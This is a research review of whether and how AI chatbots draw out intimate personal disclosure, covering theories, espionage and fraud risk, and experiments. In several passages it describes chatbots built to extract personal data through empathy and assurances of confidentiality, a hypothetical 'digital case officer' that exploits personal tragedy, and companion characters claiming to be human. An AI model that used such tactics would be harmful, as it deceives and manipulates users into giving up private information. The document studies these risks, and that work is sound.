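# AI systems that draw out intimate personal disclosure: evidence, measurement and limits

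## What it means for an AI to elicit intimate disclosure

Self-disclosure is telling another party something about oneself. People have long done it with friends, doctors and priests, and they now do it with chatbots. Elicitation is conversation that causes someone to disclose something they would not otherwise have said. Developers already test their AI systems for skill at persuasion and at breaking into computers. Elicitation is arguably a similar skill, though how strong it is and how much it should worry anyone are open questions.

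Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to accept a promotion that involves travelling twice a month. The chatbot discusses pay and career prospects, adds that constant travel wears many people down, and asks what makes the user hesitate. The user answers that the past year has been tiring. The chatbot replies that this sounds hard to deal with alone and asks whether something specific has changed. The user then writes that a neurologist diagnosed multiple sclerosis in March, and that nobody at work knows.

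Suppose a user reveals a diagnosis after a chatbot asks two questions. The chatbot elicited the disclosure if the user would have kept the diagnosis private without those questions. If the user had instead opened with the diagnosis because the advice depended on it, the disclosure would have been volunteered, since the system would neither have asked for the information nor steered towards it. A single transcript cannot establish whether the questions caused the disclosure, because some people who mention a diagnosis in their third message would have done so anyway. Showing elicitation requires comparing what people disclose under one style of conversation with what similar people disclose under another.

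Excess disclosure is personal information beyond what the user's own purpose required. This user needed to tell the chatbot that travel exhausts them, but probably did not need to name the illness. That is arguable, since an employer may owe more to someone with a recognised disability. Disclosure is often elicited without being excess, or the reverse. A doctor's question elicits information the treatment requires, while a lonely user asking about a CV may volunteer far more than the query called for.

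A system might also have inferred the illness from hints, such as the fatigue and a standing hospital appointment, without the user ever stating it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and other language models inferred attributes such as location, income, age and sex. Elicitation and inference reinforce each other, because each extra message gives the system more to infer from and a good guess suggests the next question.

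Eliciting disclosure is different from extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to reproduce personal data from its training text, as when GPT-2 leaked names and phone numbers. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) traces extraction to memorisation, a model's tendency to store and repeat training examples. Extraction is outside the scope of this report because the person affected may never have talked to the system. *Position* (2025) analysed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that memorisation received a disproportionate share of attention, while the most pressing harms lay elsewhere. For theory about disclosure in conversation, one has to turn to psychology and communication research.

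That research separates the breadth of disclosure, how many things a person tells, from its depth, how intimate they are. In *From Perception to Behavior*, a study of people chatting with people, Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2013) explain why the two need separate measures. They often rise together, because someone who talks at length about many topics usually reveals something personal. But a person can also chat freely about trivial things to seem open while avoiding intimate ones. An older coding scheme ranked facts as the least intimate disclosures and feelings as the most, and Jiang and colleagues object that this confuses the type of a disclosure with its intimacy. The diagnosis supports their objection, because it is a bare fact and surely the most intimate thing in the conversation.

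A system's capability to elicit disclosure is what it can draw out when someone sets it up to try, while its propensity is what it tends to draw out in ordinary use, without instructions to do so. Whoever deploys a chatbot usually sets it up by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. The user in the example cannot tell whether the two questions come from a system prompt about collecting health information or from the chatbot's general tendency to ask friendly follow-up questions. The distinction matters greatly for judging risk, because a system with high capability and low propensity does harm only when somebody intends it, whereas a system with high propensity leads ordinary users to say more than they meant to even though nobody planned it.

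Companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, blur this line because asking questions is part of the product. Browning (2026), in a law journal article, includes proactively asking personal questions among companions' purposes. In SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), the former CIA officer Chip Usher describes Xiaoice, a Chinese companion whose measure of success is the number of interactions with users and whose conversations average about 23 exchanges. A system tuned to prolong conversation may well ask personal questions even without instructions to gather information.

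### One skill, many users

Clinicians, survey researchers, fraudsters and intelligence officers all seek information that people have some reason to withhold, and much the same things make people more likely to disclose it. A clinician needs to know about a patient's drinking before prescribing, and a survey researcher needs truthful answers about drug use to produce a useful estimate. A fraudster wants to know the names of a target's bank and favourite grandchild, while an intelligence officer wants to know who is in debt and bitter about it.

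CREST's *Eliciting Information in Online Interactions*, from a British centre for security research, describes a way of conducting intelligence interviews by text chat. The interviewer opens in a friendly manner, says that the interviewee is free not to answer, uses open prompts, repeats some of the interviewee's own words to show attention, and expresses appreciation of how hard the subject is to talk about. This approach drew out more information than a businesslike interview did. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports that the most effective of several chatbots researchers had built to collect personal data used empathetic replies, validation of feelings, relatable stories, a non-judgmental tone and assurances of confidentiality. Most of these techniques could appear in a counselling textbook. A counsellor and a fraudster differ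 in their purpose, in whether the speaker knows that purpose, and in what happens to the information afterwards, but very little of this shows in their wording.

### Why people confide in machines

The simplest explanation is perceived anonymity, the user's belief that no person is watching, judging or able to identify them. On this account, the belief encourages disclosure whether or not it is true. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen users of AI companions, and one Replika user told them that "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". If this explanation is right, people should tell a machine more than a person. The gap should be widest for shameful matters, and it should shrink when users learn that staff may read the transcript.

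Before chatbots existed, researchers used relief at not being judged to explain why people disclose more in text chat than face to face. But Jiang and colleagues report a test of several explanations in which only direct questioning accounted for the extra disclosure. People who cannot see each other ask more questions, and more personal ones. If the same holds for machines, some of the disclosure that seems to come from relief at not being judged happens because the machine asks questions.

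Perceived anonymity also combines two concerns that users distinguish. Chiu and Foote's interviewees talked to their companions about mental health and family trouble, yet many withheld full names and photographs. They worried about the company rather than about the chatbot gossiping. Chiu and Foote call concern about the conversation partner horizontal privacy and concern about the institution vertical privacy. They point out that with a companion, the partner and the data collector are the same system.

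In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues developed the "computers are social actors" account, according to which people apply social rules to machines out of habit, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. One of these rules is reciprocity, the tendency to answer a partner's disclosure with one of similar intimacy. If this account is right, users should respond to a chatbot that claims to have had a bad year by disclosing something similarly personal, and making the chatbot more humanlike should strengthen the effect.

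Whether that should work depends on why people reciprocate. Jiang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is exchange, in which a disclosure exposes the speaker and the listener feels obliged to disclose something of equal value. A chatbot has exposed nothing, so a user who keeps this in mind has no such obligation. The second is modelling, in which people who are unsure how to behave with a stranger take the stranger's behaviour as a guide. It then hardly matters whether the stranger has anything to lose, so reciprocity with machines is much less surprising. Some systems also make it less clear to users that they are talking to a machine. In November 2026, Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* that characters on the companion platform Character.AI had said they were human when asked. One of them was playing Oscar Wilde, so not every user would have taken the answer literally.

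Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, describes intimacy as developing in steps, with partners disclosing superficial things first and more personal things as the relationship develops. For chatbots, it predicts that users will disclose little of depth in a first conversation and more over the following weeks, and that a very personal question will put them off if it comes too soon. Memory should also matter a great deal, because a chatbot that forgets earlier conversations returns the relationship to the first step. Users' accounts fit this fairly well. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees began by sharing "basic things" and told the companion more as it came to seem more human, and several said that their companion's memory of past conversations made the relationship feel meaningful.

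Another account is the privacy trade-off, in which people weigh the benefits of disclosure, such as comfort or advice that fits, against the risks, and decide how much to tell. They should disclose more as the benefit grows and less when the risk becomes vivid, and a warm tone should matter only so far as it changes their estimate of either. Chiu and Foote found much of this reasoning in their interviews. Interviewees saw vulnerable disclosures as the way to better conversations, one kept to secrets in the "medium range", and several worried more about the platform losing their data than about its having too much. The account does not easily explain the interviewee who found it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake", because it treats disclosure as a deliberate choice.

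These accounts differ on whether people disclose more to a chatbot that seems human. If people confide because nobody is there, then a name, a face and a warm voice should reduce disclosure by making it seem that somebody is. If they confide because social habits carry over, the same features should increase it. Social penetration theory also predicts an increase, given time, while the trade-off account makes no firm prediction. In Chiu and Foote's interviews, one user gave "just a bot" as a reason for telling more, and another gave "more human". Interviews with fifteen people, some of them from a Replika forum, cannot show which is the real cause, and people are not always good judges of why they talked. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) also allow that human-like features may bring either comfort and trust or discomfort and inhibition.

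Part of the conflict may disappear because "seeming human" can refer either to the machine label, which is what a user has learned about whether the partner is a computer or a person, or to manner, which is how the partner talks. A user can feel unjudged because they know the partner is a machine, yet talk to it as they would to a friend because its manner is human. The Replika user who valued "just a bot" also got emotional support from it much like that of actual friends. On this reading, people disclose most to an openly artificial partner with a very human manner, which is roughly what companion companies sell. Testing the whole idea requires an experiment that varies both the label and the manner.

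The accounts also differ on when deep disclosure happens. Perceived anonymity predicts that people will confide deeply at once, as they might to a stranger on a train whom they will never meet again, while social penetration theory predicts that depth comes late. The two effects may even work against each other, because people start to care about a companion's opinion of them once it has become a friend. Some of Chiu and Foote's interviewees already worried that certain revelations would change how the companion responded to them.

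### When a disclosure breaks a norm

None of this settles whether a given disclosure was bad. Many writers on privacy approach that question through the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Register and colleagues list five parameters of such a norm: the person the information is about, the sender, the receiver, the type of information, and the conventional rule for passing it on. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness breaks the rule of confidentiality, though the patient did nothing wrong in telling the doctor. In the promotion example, the user is both subject and sender, the information concerns health, and the receiver is a chatbot and, behind it, a company. It is unclear whether the rule is that of a friend's confidence,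 a consultation, or a commercial service's terms, and the conversation moved from careers advice towards the first of these without anyone acknowledging the change. When a new practice breaks a norm, Nissenbaum's method is to ask how the breach affects the purposes of the setting and wider interests, and to advise against the practice if the overall effect is bad. The method requires an established setting, which talk with a chatbot hardly has yet.

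### Whether the capability is dangerous

Blackmail is the crudest way to turn disclosure into harm. In Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot*, the intelligence analyst Campbell (2023) pointed to the fetishes and nude photographs that users share with companions as ready material for it. A blackmailer also needs to know who sent them, so users who withhold their names have some protection. Fraud requires less, because small true details make a false story believable, and King's College London warns of scammers gathering personal information in bulk. Manipulation uses what a person has revealed about their motives. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) describes a system that works out whether someone responds to flattery, ideology or greed and tailors its pressure to match. It warns that without explicit limits, such a system might exploit a personal tragedy because that is the most efficient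 approach.

Intimate disclosure to an AI can lead to harm even when nobody intends it, however. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a system acquires someone's information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. A chatbot may have only weak access, in which case a user who feels that nobody is listening is right until a person opens the log. But weak access is enough for an algorithm to reject a job or mortgage application. The risk of harm also depends heavily on who keeps the log. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found small teams and solo developers behind some companion sites, in a market that draws as many as 90 million visits a month from the United Kingdom alone.

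Tricksters and spies did all this before computers, so the argument that AI changes things rests on scale, patience, memory and cost. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* estimates that a case officer (an intelligence officer who recruits and runs human sources) could handle about five sources during the Cold War. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US nonprofit, imagines a "digital case officer" that tends dozens or hundreds of such relationships at once, keeps up small talk for months before asking for anything, and recalls every past conversation word for word. SCSP is projecting what technology might allow, not describing a working system. The cost could still be low, since the chatbots in the King's College London study ran on off-the-shelf models. If social penetration theory is right, patience may matter most, because intimate disclosure comes late in a relationship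 and a human officer runs out of time first.

ChinaTalk takes the intelligence argument furthest. The essay argues that people with power and secrets will come to depend on AI companions, and that a foreign state with access to those companions could search the conversations for anyone who has both secret knowledge and a grievance. The state could then choose when to approach them and what to say, and many targets would never know that they were leaking. Usher, who works for SCSP, estimates that Xiaoice has about 660 million users and that Talkie, another Chinese companion, has about 11 million in the United States. He notes that Chinese law requires companies to hand over data on demand. When the SpyCast interviewer asks whether this might be happening now, he says he worries that it is but gives no example.

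In 2023, Campbell saw no sign that the most popular apps were exploitative and thought the danger lay with little-known developers who could hide among the imitators. The closest documented case involves professional networking sites. AEI's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) reports that on June 3 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint bulletin about China's use of these sites. This is good evidence that China is interested in reaching people online, but it isn't evidence about AI companions.

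The intelligence argument also conflates two kinds of system. SCSP's digital case officer poses as a human, for instance as a fellow researcher on a message board, whereas users normally know that a companion is a machine. Perceived anonymity does not help the case officer, because its target believes a person is listening, so any advantage machines have as confidants applies only to the companion.

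Even proponents are unsure how far a machine can get. SCSP describes a system that builds rapport with hundreds of people, but also holds that winning the trust needed to make someone betray their country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, expects human spies to remain valuable for other reasons. He predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap for everyone and flood digital channels with disinformation. He grants that leading models already rival people at persuasion in specific, bounded settings, so his defence of human spying is compatible with machines becoming very good at getting people to talk.

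The first argument against calling these systems "dangerous" is that some people want such a listener. Browning focuses mostly on the harms but acknowledges studies in which companions eased loneliness and anxiety. SpyCast's guest also grants that people benefit. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees turned to Replika to avoid burdening anyone else. The chatbot may be the first listener the user with multiple sclerosis has had since March, and a developer who trained it never to ask questions would have made it worse at something that user needed.

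Another argument is that harm depends on what happens to the information. A disclosure does little damage if the system deletes it when the conversation ends, but the same disclosure, elicited in the same way, may do a great deal if the system sells it. On this view, controls should apply to storage and use, and calling skilled listening dangerous makes no more sense than calling a good bedside manner dangerous. People can also protect themselves. Several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees gave false names, and the role-players in CREST's chat interviews changed the subject or claimed a poor memory.

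Those who favour the label can answer that speakers cannot foresee how their disclosures will be used later. Companies change owners, databases leak, and a companion's record does not fade as a friend's memory does. Even without misuse, the speaker may lose something. Register and colleagues treat control over one's personal information as part of autonomy, so someone led to say more than they meant has given up some of that control, although they deny that less privacy is always bad and offer no overall verdict on AI agents. The disagreement depends partly on a factual question, which is how much a chatbot's conversation leads people to disclose beyond what they would have said anyway. If the effect is small, the danger lies in the stored data, but if it is large, rules about storage would not address the chatbot's influence.

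## Experiments on whether people confide more in a machine than in a person

### Questionnaires on a computer

From the late 1960s, researchers moved medical and psychological questionnaires onto computers, and some ran experiments to see whether people answered differently there than on paper or to an interviewer. In *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, Weisband and Kiesler (1996) combined 39 of these experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, in a meta-analysis (a statistical average over many studies). To put the experiments on one scale, they subtracted the average disclosure in the comparison format from the average on the computer, then divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. This effect size, d, averaged 0.33 in favour of the computer, which means that the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 63 per cent of the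 people in the comparison group did.

The effect was much larger when the computer was compared with a face-to-face interview (d = 0.62) than with a paper form (d = 0.20). A paper form has no interviewer either, so most of the computer's advantage over an interview seems to have come from removing the interviewer.

Effects were also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). Weisband and Kiesler counted a question as sensitive if casual acquaintances would not normally discuss the subject, as with mental illness, drug use or a criminal record. Medical and psychiatric patients showed larger effects than students or other adults. Patients may feel exposed because other people's decisions affect their lives so much, but Weisband and Kiesler acknowledge that the patients may also have known less about computers. Results varied considerably across the 39 experiments, and removing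 six extreme results lowered the overall average to 0.21.

The effect also shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to a much lower figure in the early 1990s. People may have grown more careful as they learned what computers could do with their answers, although students, who presumably knew computers better than most, did not show a smaller effect than other adults. Later evidence suggests that the decline did not last. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled 48 samples, with about 125,000 respondents, that compared computers with paper. The odds of reporting drug use, sexual behaviour and similar matters were about a fifth higher on the computer (an odds ratio of 1.19). In the American samples, the estimated advantage fell from 25 per cent in 1995 to 8 per cent in 2000, then rose to 19 per cent in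 2005.

Gnambs and Kaspar also found a larger gap for heroin and cocaine than for smoking and drinking. Whether other people were in the room mattered more, with a predicted odds ratio of 1.61 for people who answer alone and 1.18 for people who answer in a group. Both results fit the perceived-anonymity explanation.

A questionnaire is a poor model of a chatbot, however, because it asks everyone the same things and never follows up an answer. Weisband and Kiesler wrote that if people are less guarded at a keyboard, the world had found "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people". But they also cited an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people revealed less to a talking face on a screen than to the same "counsellor" in plain text. If a face alone can make people disclose less, a machine that behaves like an interviewer might lose the advantage that a form has.

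### A virtual interviewer with a hidden operator

The best-known test of that possibility is *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), from the University of Southern California. It used SimSensei, an animated figure that interviews people aloud about their mental health. The interview opens with easy questions, such as where the person is from, moves on to symptoms, such as how well they sleep, and ends with something cheerful, such as what they are most proud of. The figure nods, smiles, offers sympathy and asks people to say more.

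SimSensei existed in two versions. In one, software chose every question and response. In the other, a person in another room chose from the same library of questions and responses, an arrangement that researchers call Wizard of Oz. Whichever version participants used, the experimenters told them at random that either a computer or a person controlled the figure. Some participants were therefore wrong about what controlled it, which let the experimenters separate the effect of believing it was a machine from the effect of what was actually in control.

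Participants told that the interviewer was automated reported less fear that it would judge them, with an average score of 16.54 against 18.61 for those told that a person controlled it (F(1,130) = 4.90, p = .03). They also scored lower on impression management, a questionnaire measure of how far people present themselves as better than they are (56.29 against 59.76; F(1,141) = 3.88, p = .05). Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. The fear result is therefore moderately strong, and the impression-management result is at the conventional threshold. Gratch and colleagues give an effect size of 0.75 for fear, but their means and F value imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 they give for impression management.

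In this experiment, what participants were told about who ran the interviewer affected their feelings, but whether a person or a computer actually ran it made no significant difference to either measure. The automated version made more mistakes, and participants rated it as harder to use, but they were no more afraid of it.

The experimenters told the "human" group that a colleague in another room would "be able to see and hear you on this screen". They told the "computer" group that the system took in sound and video and used equations to choose its replies. They told both groups that the set-up preserved their anonymity, but only the "human" group expected a stranger to be watching. The comparison therefore tests the effect of being observed at least as much as the effect of talking to a machine. Participants' remarks support this reading. One who had been told about the colleague complained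 about people listening in and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." That person objected to being watched, and might have objected just as much to a colleague watching an automated interview.

Exclusions weaken the result further. Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist. They dropped 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had found out what the participant had been told, nine in which the automated system failed, and everyone who said afterwards that they had not believed the label they were given. They report a sample of 154 people, 77 under each label, so at least 55 people, nearly a quarter of those recruited, must have failed the belief check.

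Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if the researchers keep everyone they assigned. Suppose some anxious people in the "computer" group suspected that a person was secretly watching. Excluding them because they disbelieved the label would make the group look less fearful, even if the label had changed nobody's feelings. Comparing all participants as originally assigned would avoid this bias, although those who disbelieved the label would dilute any real effect.

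People also usually cite the experiment for more than it measured. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had only participants' own reports of their inclination to disclose, with no objective measure of what anyone disclosed. In a journal version of the work, human coders and facial-expression software also judged the "computer" group more willing to share openly and to show sadness, according to USC ICT's *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), a news item from the institute that built SimSensei. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the participants were not rating themselves. Still, someone can look sad while saying very little, and the journal version used the same two labels, so the comparison still involves a stranger in the next room.

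### Chatbots that people believe are chatbots

Most later experiments used typed conversation, and most found that people confided no more in a machine than in a person. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, the communication researcher Annabell Ho describes an experiment that she ran with Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner and published in 2018. They randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings about a concern or more factual matters, with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. The partner was always a person, so the quality of the conversation stayed roughly constant and only the label changed. A real chatbot of the time would have been much clumsier, which might have caused any difference in the results.

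In the published experiment, talking about feelings had equivalent emotional, relational and psychological effects whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. This gives good reason to think that confiding in a supposed machine can help as much as confiding in a person, but it does not establish that people confide equally in both. How much people disclose can vary independently of how they feel afterwards, and in a Stanford dissertation, Ho (2018) reports that disclosure behaviour did vary with the partner's identity.

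*Digital Confessions* (2024) assigned 286 people to a human or a chatbot, with either high or low empathy, and asked them how intimate their disclosures had been. The human and chatbot groups gave similar answers. People feared judgment less from the chatbot, as in the SimSensei experiment, but trusted the human more. Only perceived anonymity directly predicted how intimate people said their disclosures were.

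People feared judgment less with the machine, but their reported intimacy was no higher, which does not fit the usual interpretation of the SimSensei result, that less fear leads to more disclosure. Perhaps greater trust in the human offset the lower fear with the machine, or perhaps fear of judgment matters less than researchers assumed. The experimenters did not assign people to feel anonymous, so the finding about anonymity also has two possible explanations. Feeling anonymous may have led people to disclose more, or people who disclose easily may also worry less about being identified. If the groups were equal, about 143 people talked to each kind of partner, which gives roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.33. The study could easily have missed an effect half that size.

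One small experiment found the opposite of the SimSensei pattern. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. Laban told Dolan that the effects were not dramatic.

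Most participants suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban concludes that the introduction alone changed how people behaved, even if they didn't believe it. That would fit the "computers are social actors" account. But people who suspected Sam was a chatbot may also have guessed what the experiment was about, especially since each participant met both partners and could compare the introductions. Some may have thought it polite to write more to a named research assistant. Twenty-two participants are too few to distinguish these explanations.

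The experiments disagree on the size of the effect, and one attempt to pool them found almost no average difference. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments in which people dealt with a machine or a human that performed equally well. Across nine studies and 21 effects, the average difference in self-disclosure was 0.025 of a standard deviation in favour of the machine, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference over some difference by about 11 to 1.

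That interval excludes an effect close to the 0.62 that Weisband and Kiesler found for computer forms compared with live interviewers. The two results are compatible if the absence of a listener affects disclosure more than the use of a computer does. A chatbot that greets people and answers them acts somewhat like a listener, so it may bring back some of the self-consciousness that a form on a screen removes. Sproull's results with a talking face fit this explanation, though none of these studies was designed to test it.

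Zhou and colleagues did not examine when machines drew out more or less disclosure, because the differences between results were not statistically significant. But a test for such differences has little power with only nine studies. They estimated that about 45 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so an average near zero could hide a machine advantage on some subjects and a human advantage on others. Because these experiments keep performance equal, they test whether people tell a partner different things because it is a machine, not whether a particular chatbot, with its own habits of sympathy and questioning, is better at getting people to talk than a particular person.

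### Why the results disagree

Much of the dispute over the machine label arises because researchers measure different things and call them all disclosure. Gratch and colleagues measured fear of judgment, *Digital Confessions* measured how intimate people thought they had been, and Warren-Smith and colleagues counted words. None of these is the same as depth. A word count would rank a hundred words on a gym routine above five on a diagnosis. Measures conflicted even within the Warren-Smith experiment, where people wrote more to Sam but expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, to Chatbot D12. Anyone who considers emotional language the better sign of openness could conclude that people were more open with the chatbot.

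A subtler problem with self-rated intimacy is that people may judge a disclosure partly by who heard it. Telling a stranger about a divorce may feel very intimate, while typing the same sentence to a program may not. If so, two groups could give the same average rating even though the chatbot group had revealed more. Having readers rate the transcripts without knowing which partner each participant had would avoid this problem. The human coders in the journal version of the SimSensei work come closest to this, and they found a difference in the machine's favour, which is a reason not to treat the null results as final.

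Subject matter probably explains some of the disagreement too. The questionnaires showed the largest effects for illegal drugs and other matters that people hide, and SimSensei asked about psychological symptoms. Sam and Chatbot D12 asked about physical health, work, social life and personal goals, most of which people would discuss with a research assistant without embarrassment. On such subjects there is little shame for a machine to reduce, and people may give longer answers to a person out of politeness. If so, the machine label increases disclosure mainly on shameful subjects, and the human label does so on ordinary ones.

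*Digital Confessions* is the main difficulty for this explanation, because it studied intimate information and still found no difference. One possible reply is that intimate information is not always stigmatised. Grief is intimate, but few people expect anyone to think less of them for it, whereas admitting to cocaine use or suicidal thoughts can lead to job loss or unwanted treatment. A proper test would randomly assign people both a label and a stigmatised or merely personal subject, then have blind coders rate what they said. Ho's comparison of emotional and factual conversations had roughly this design, but its published outcome was well-being.

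The most important difference may be whether the "human" label implied that someone was watching. For the SimSensei participants, "human" meant a stranger who could see their faces and hear their voices. Sam was only a name in a text window, and most people doubted that Sam existed. People should be more guarded when the label adds a watcher, but not necessarily when it adds only a friendly name. This would explain why the results of the two experiments point in opposite directions, and it fits the finding in *Digital Confessions* that perceived anonymity predicted intimacy when the other measures did not.

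One experiment helps to separate the two ideas because all its participants talked to an openly artificial chatbot. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 people talked to the chatbot in two sessions about a day apart. For half of them, it introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation. For the rest, it introduced itself as a companion that would remember and get to know them, and the earlier conversation appeared on the screen in the second session. One session dealt with loneliness and broken relationships, and the other with books, food, music and sport.

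When the questions about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the "stranger" (5.9 on a seven-point scale) than with the "companion" (5.2). When the easy subjects came first, the gap in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed discussing loneliness more with the companion. Some said the companion felt intrusive when it asked about painful things straight away. So, at least early on, people's comfort with a machine depends on what they expect it to remember, and a promise to remember makes them somewhat less comfortable.

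Comfort did not clearly lead to more disclosure, though. People wrote an average of about 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, a difference that was not statistically significant, and they rated themselves as about equally honest with both. Cox and colleagues did not examine what people wrote, so the experiment does not show whether anyone revealed more intimate things. With an ethics board's approval, the researchers also logged every conversation, including those the "stranger" had said it would forget. Users can therefore believe a conversation has been forgotten when it has been stored.

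All this limits how far the SimSensei result carries over to commercial chatbots. A university researcher explicitly assured its "computer" group of anonymity, and the alternative was a person watching live. A companion app's user has an account with a company that may keep the transcript, so talking to a machine does not guarantee privacy. Some users know this, as Chiu and Foote's interviewees did when they withheld their full names. The missing experiment would tell some people that staff may read their chats with a machine, and tell others that nobody ever will. It would repeat both conditions with a human partner who cannot see or identify the participants, and who would have to read along but need keep no record. If the idea about observation is right, the assurance about later readers should affect disclosure more than whether the partner is a machine.

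Current evidence suggests that people fear judgment more when they believe somebody is watching, and that simply labelling the listener a "chatbot" has little effect, on average, on how much they disclose. A sizeable effect on disclosure about stigmatised topics is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from questionnaires, which don't involve a conversation.

### Friends, silence and the passing of time

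In nearly all these experiments the human partner was a stranger, whereas outside the laboratory people mostly confide in friends, relatives and professionals they have chosen. A chatbot that draws out as much as an unknown research assistant may still draw out far less than a sister would, or far more if the secret concerns the family. The experiments also assign people a partner, while chatbot users have chosen the chatbot over whoever else was available. For some secrets, the alternative to telling a chatbot is telling no one. Experiments that require everyone to talk to a partner cannot detect these disclosures, which may be the most important ones.

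The fixed scripts are another limitation. Researchers give both groups the same questions so that only the label differs. This isolates the label's effect but removes most of what a skilled listener does, so the experiments don't test a system's ability to notice hesitation and ask about it. They also provide little evidence about excess disclosure, because participants came to answer personal questions and an intimate answer served the purpose of the session. Many were also paid volunteers who risked little by being open and could end their involvement when the session ended.

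None of these experiments covers the weeks and months over which people get attached to a companion. The longest chatbot experiment, by Cox and colleagues, consisted of two conversations averaging about four minutes. Comfort and closeness rose slightly between sessions, even over one day, but this is weak support for a theory about how relationships develop.

Weak evidence suggests that people may become less candid with a virtual human over time. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which patients who kept talking to a virtual human gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while patients using a text-based system became less inclined to do so. If that holds more widely, a single session would show people's early openness and miss their later reluctance. It would also miss the opposite pattern, in which months of conversation persuade a guarded person to disclose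 what they would have withheld on the first day.

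## Experiments on reciprocity, question order and conversational style

The experiments on labels mostly held the conversation constant, but other researchers have varied it. A chatbot can disclose something first, start with easy questions and work up to intimate ones, respond with sympathy, or ask follow-up questions. Any of these might draw out more disclosure, but many studies change several at once, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

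### Disclosing first

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) used a computer to ask people questions about themselves. For some of them, the program displayed a fact about the computer before each question. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which the program stated that the machine could run at up to 266 MHz, that few users needed such speed, and that "this computer rarely gets used to its full potential". It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?"

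People who read such statements revealed more than people who got only the questions. People also revealed more when the program moved from mild questions to intimate ones. In a second experiment, Moon found that exchanging intimate information with a computer could change how people behaved as consumers in later interactions. A seller might therefore profit from an intimate conversation even if the information were useless.

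Moon's result fits the "computers are social actors" account, because people seem to have applied the rule of reciprocity to a machine that had confided nothing. Every statement in the example could be true of a computer, but the program made them sound like a disappointment. In 2001 the psychologist Adam Joinson tried a similar exchange in web surveys, with the researcher rather than the computer disclosing first, and also found some reciprocity.

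A larger web survey suggests that being told a fact does not always lead people to disclose more in return. Themistocleous and colleagues asked 1,276 people in the United Kingdom 18 questions, on topics from travel to sexual partners, and let them decline to answer. Some respondents first read an unrelated fact about the fictional company behind the survey, such as the number of countries it operated in. They answered 90.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 92.0 per cent for people who read no statement. Explaining why the company wanted each piece of information raised the figure slightly, to 93.3 per cent. This is only a weak test of reciprocity, because such a fact is not intimate and gives respondents little to reciprocate.

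In a study published in 2020, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested the idea over three weeks with 47 students at a university in Japan. The students chatted with a bot on Facebook Messenger for seven to ten minutes a day. It asked all of them about their mood and their day. Every other day it also asked two sensitive questions they could skip, such as whether anyone had ever abused them. One group had no other conversation with the bot. The other two groups also made small talk with it, and the bot gave one group bland answers about itself and the other detailed answers containing feelings and opinions.

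Both small-talk groups disclosed deeper feelings in response to the sensitive questions than the first group did, and the gap widened from about the second week. This partly supports social penetration theory, which predicts that disclosure deepens over time. But the first group had neither the small talk nor the chatbot's disclosures, so its members may simply have felt less at ease. One of them compared the daily chat to filling in a survey.

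The two small-talk groups make a fairer comparison because they discussed the same topics. The more open chatbot got longer answers to the sensitive questions, but coders did not find significantly deeper disclosure. The difference in length may also be less certain than it looks. The analysis allowed for differences between questions but apparently not between people, so a few talkative students could have produced much of the difference. The students did not generally become more open over time. Their diary entries grew shorter after the first ten days and contained less about their feelings by the third week.

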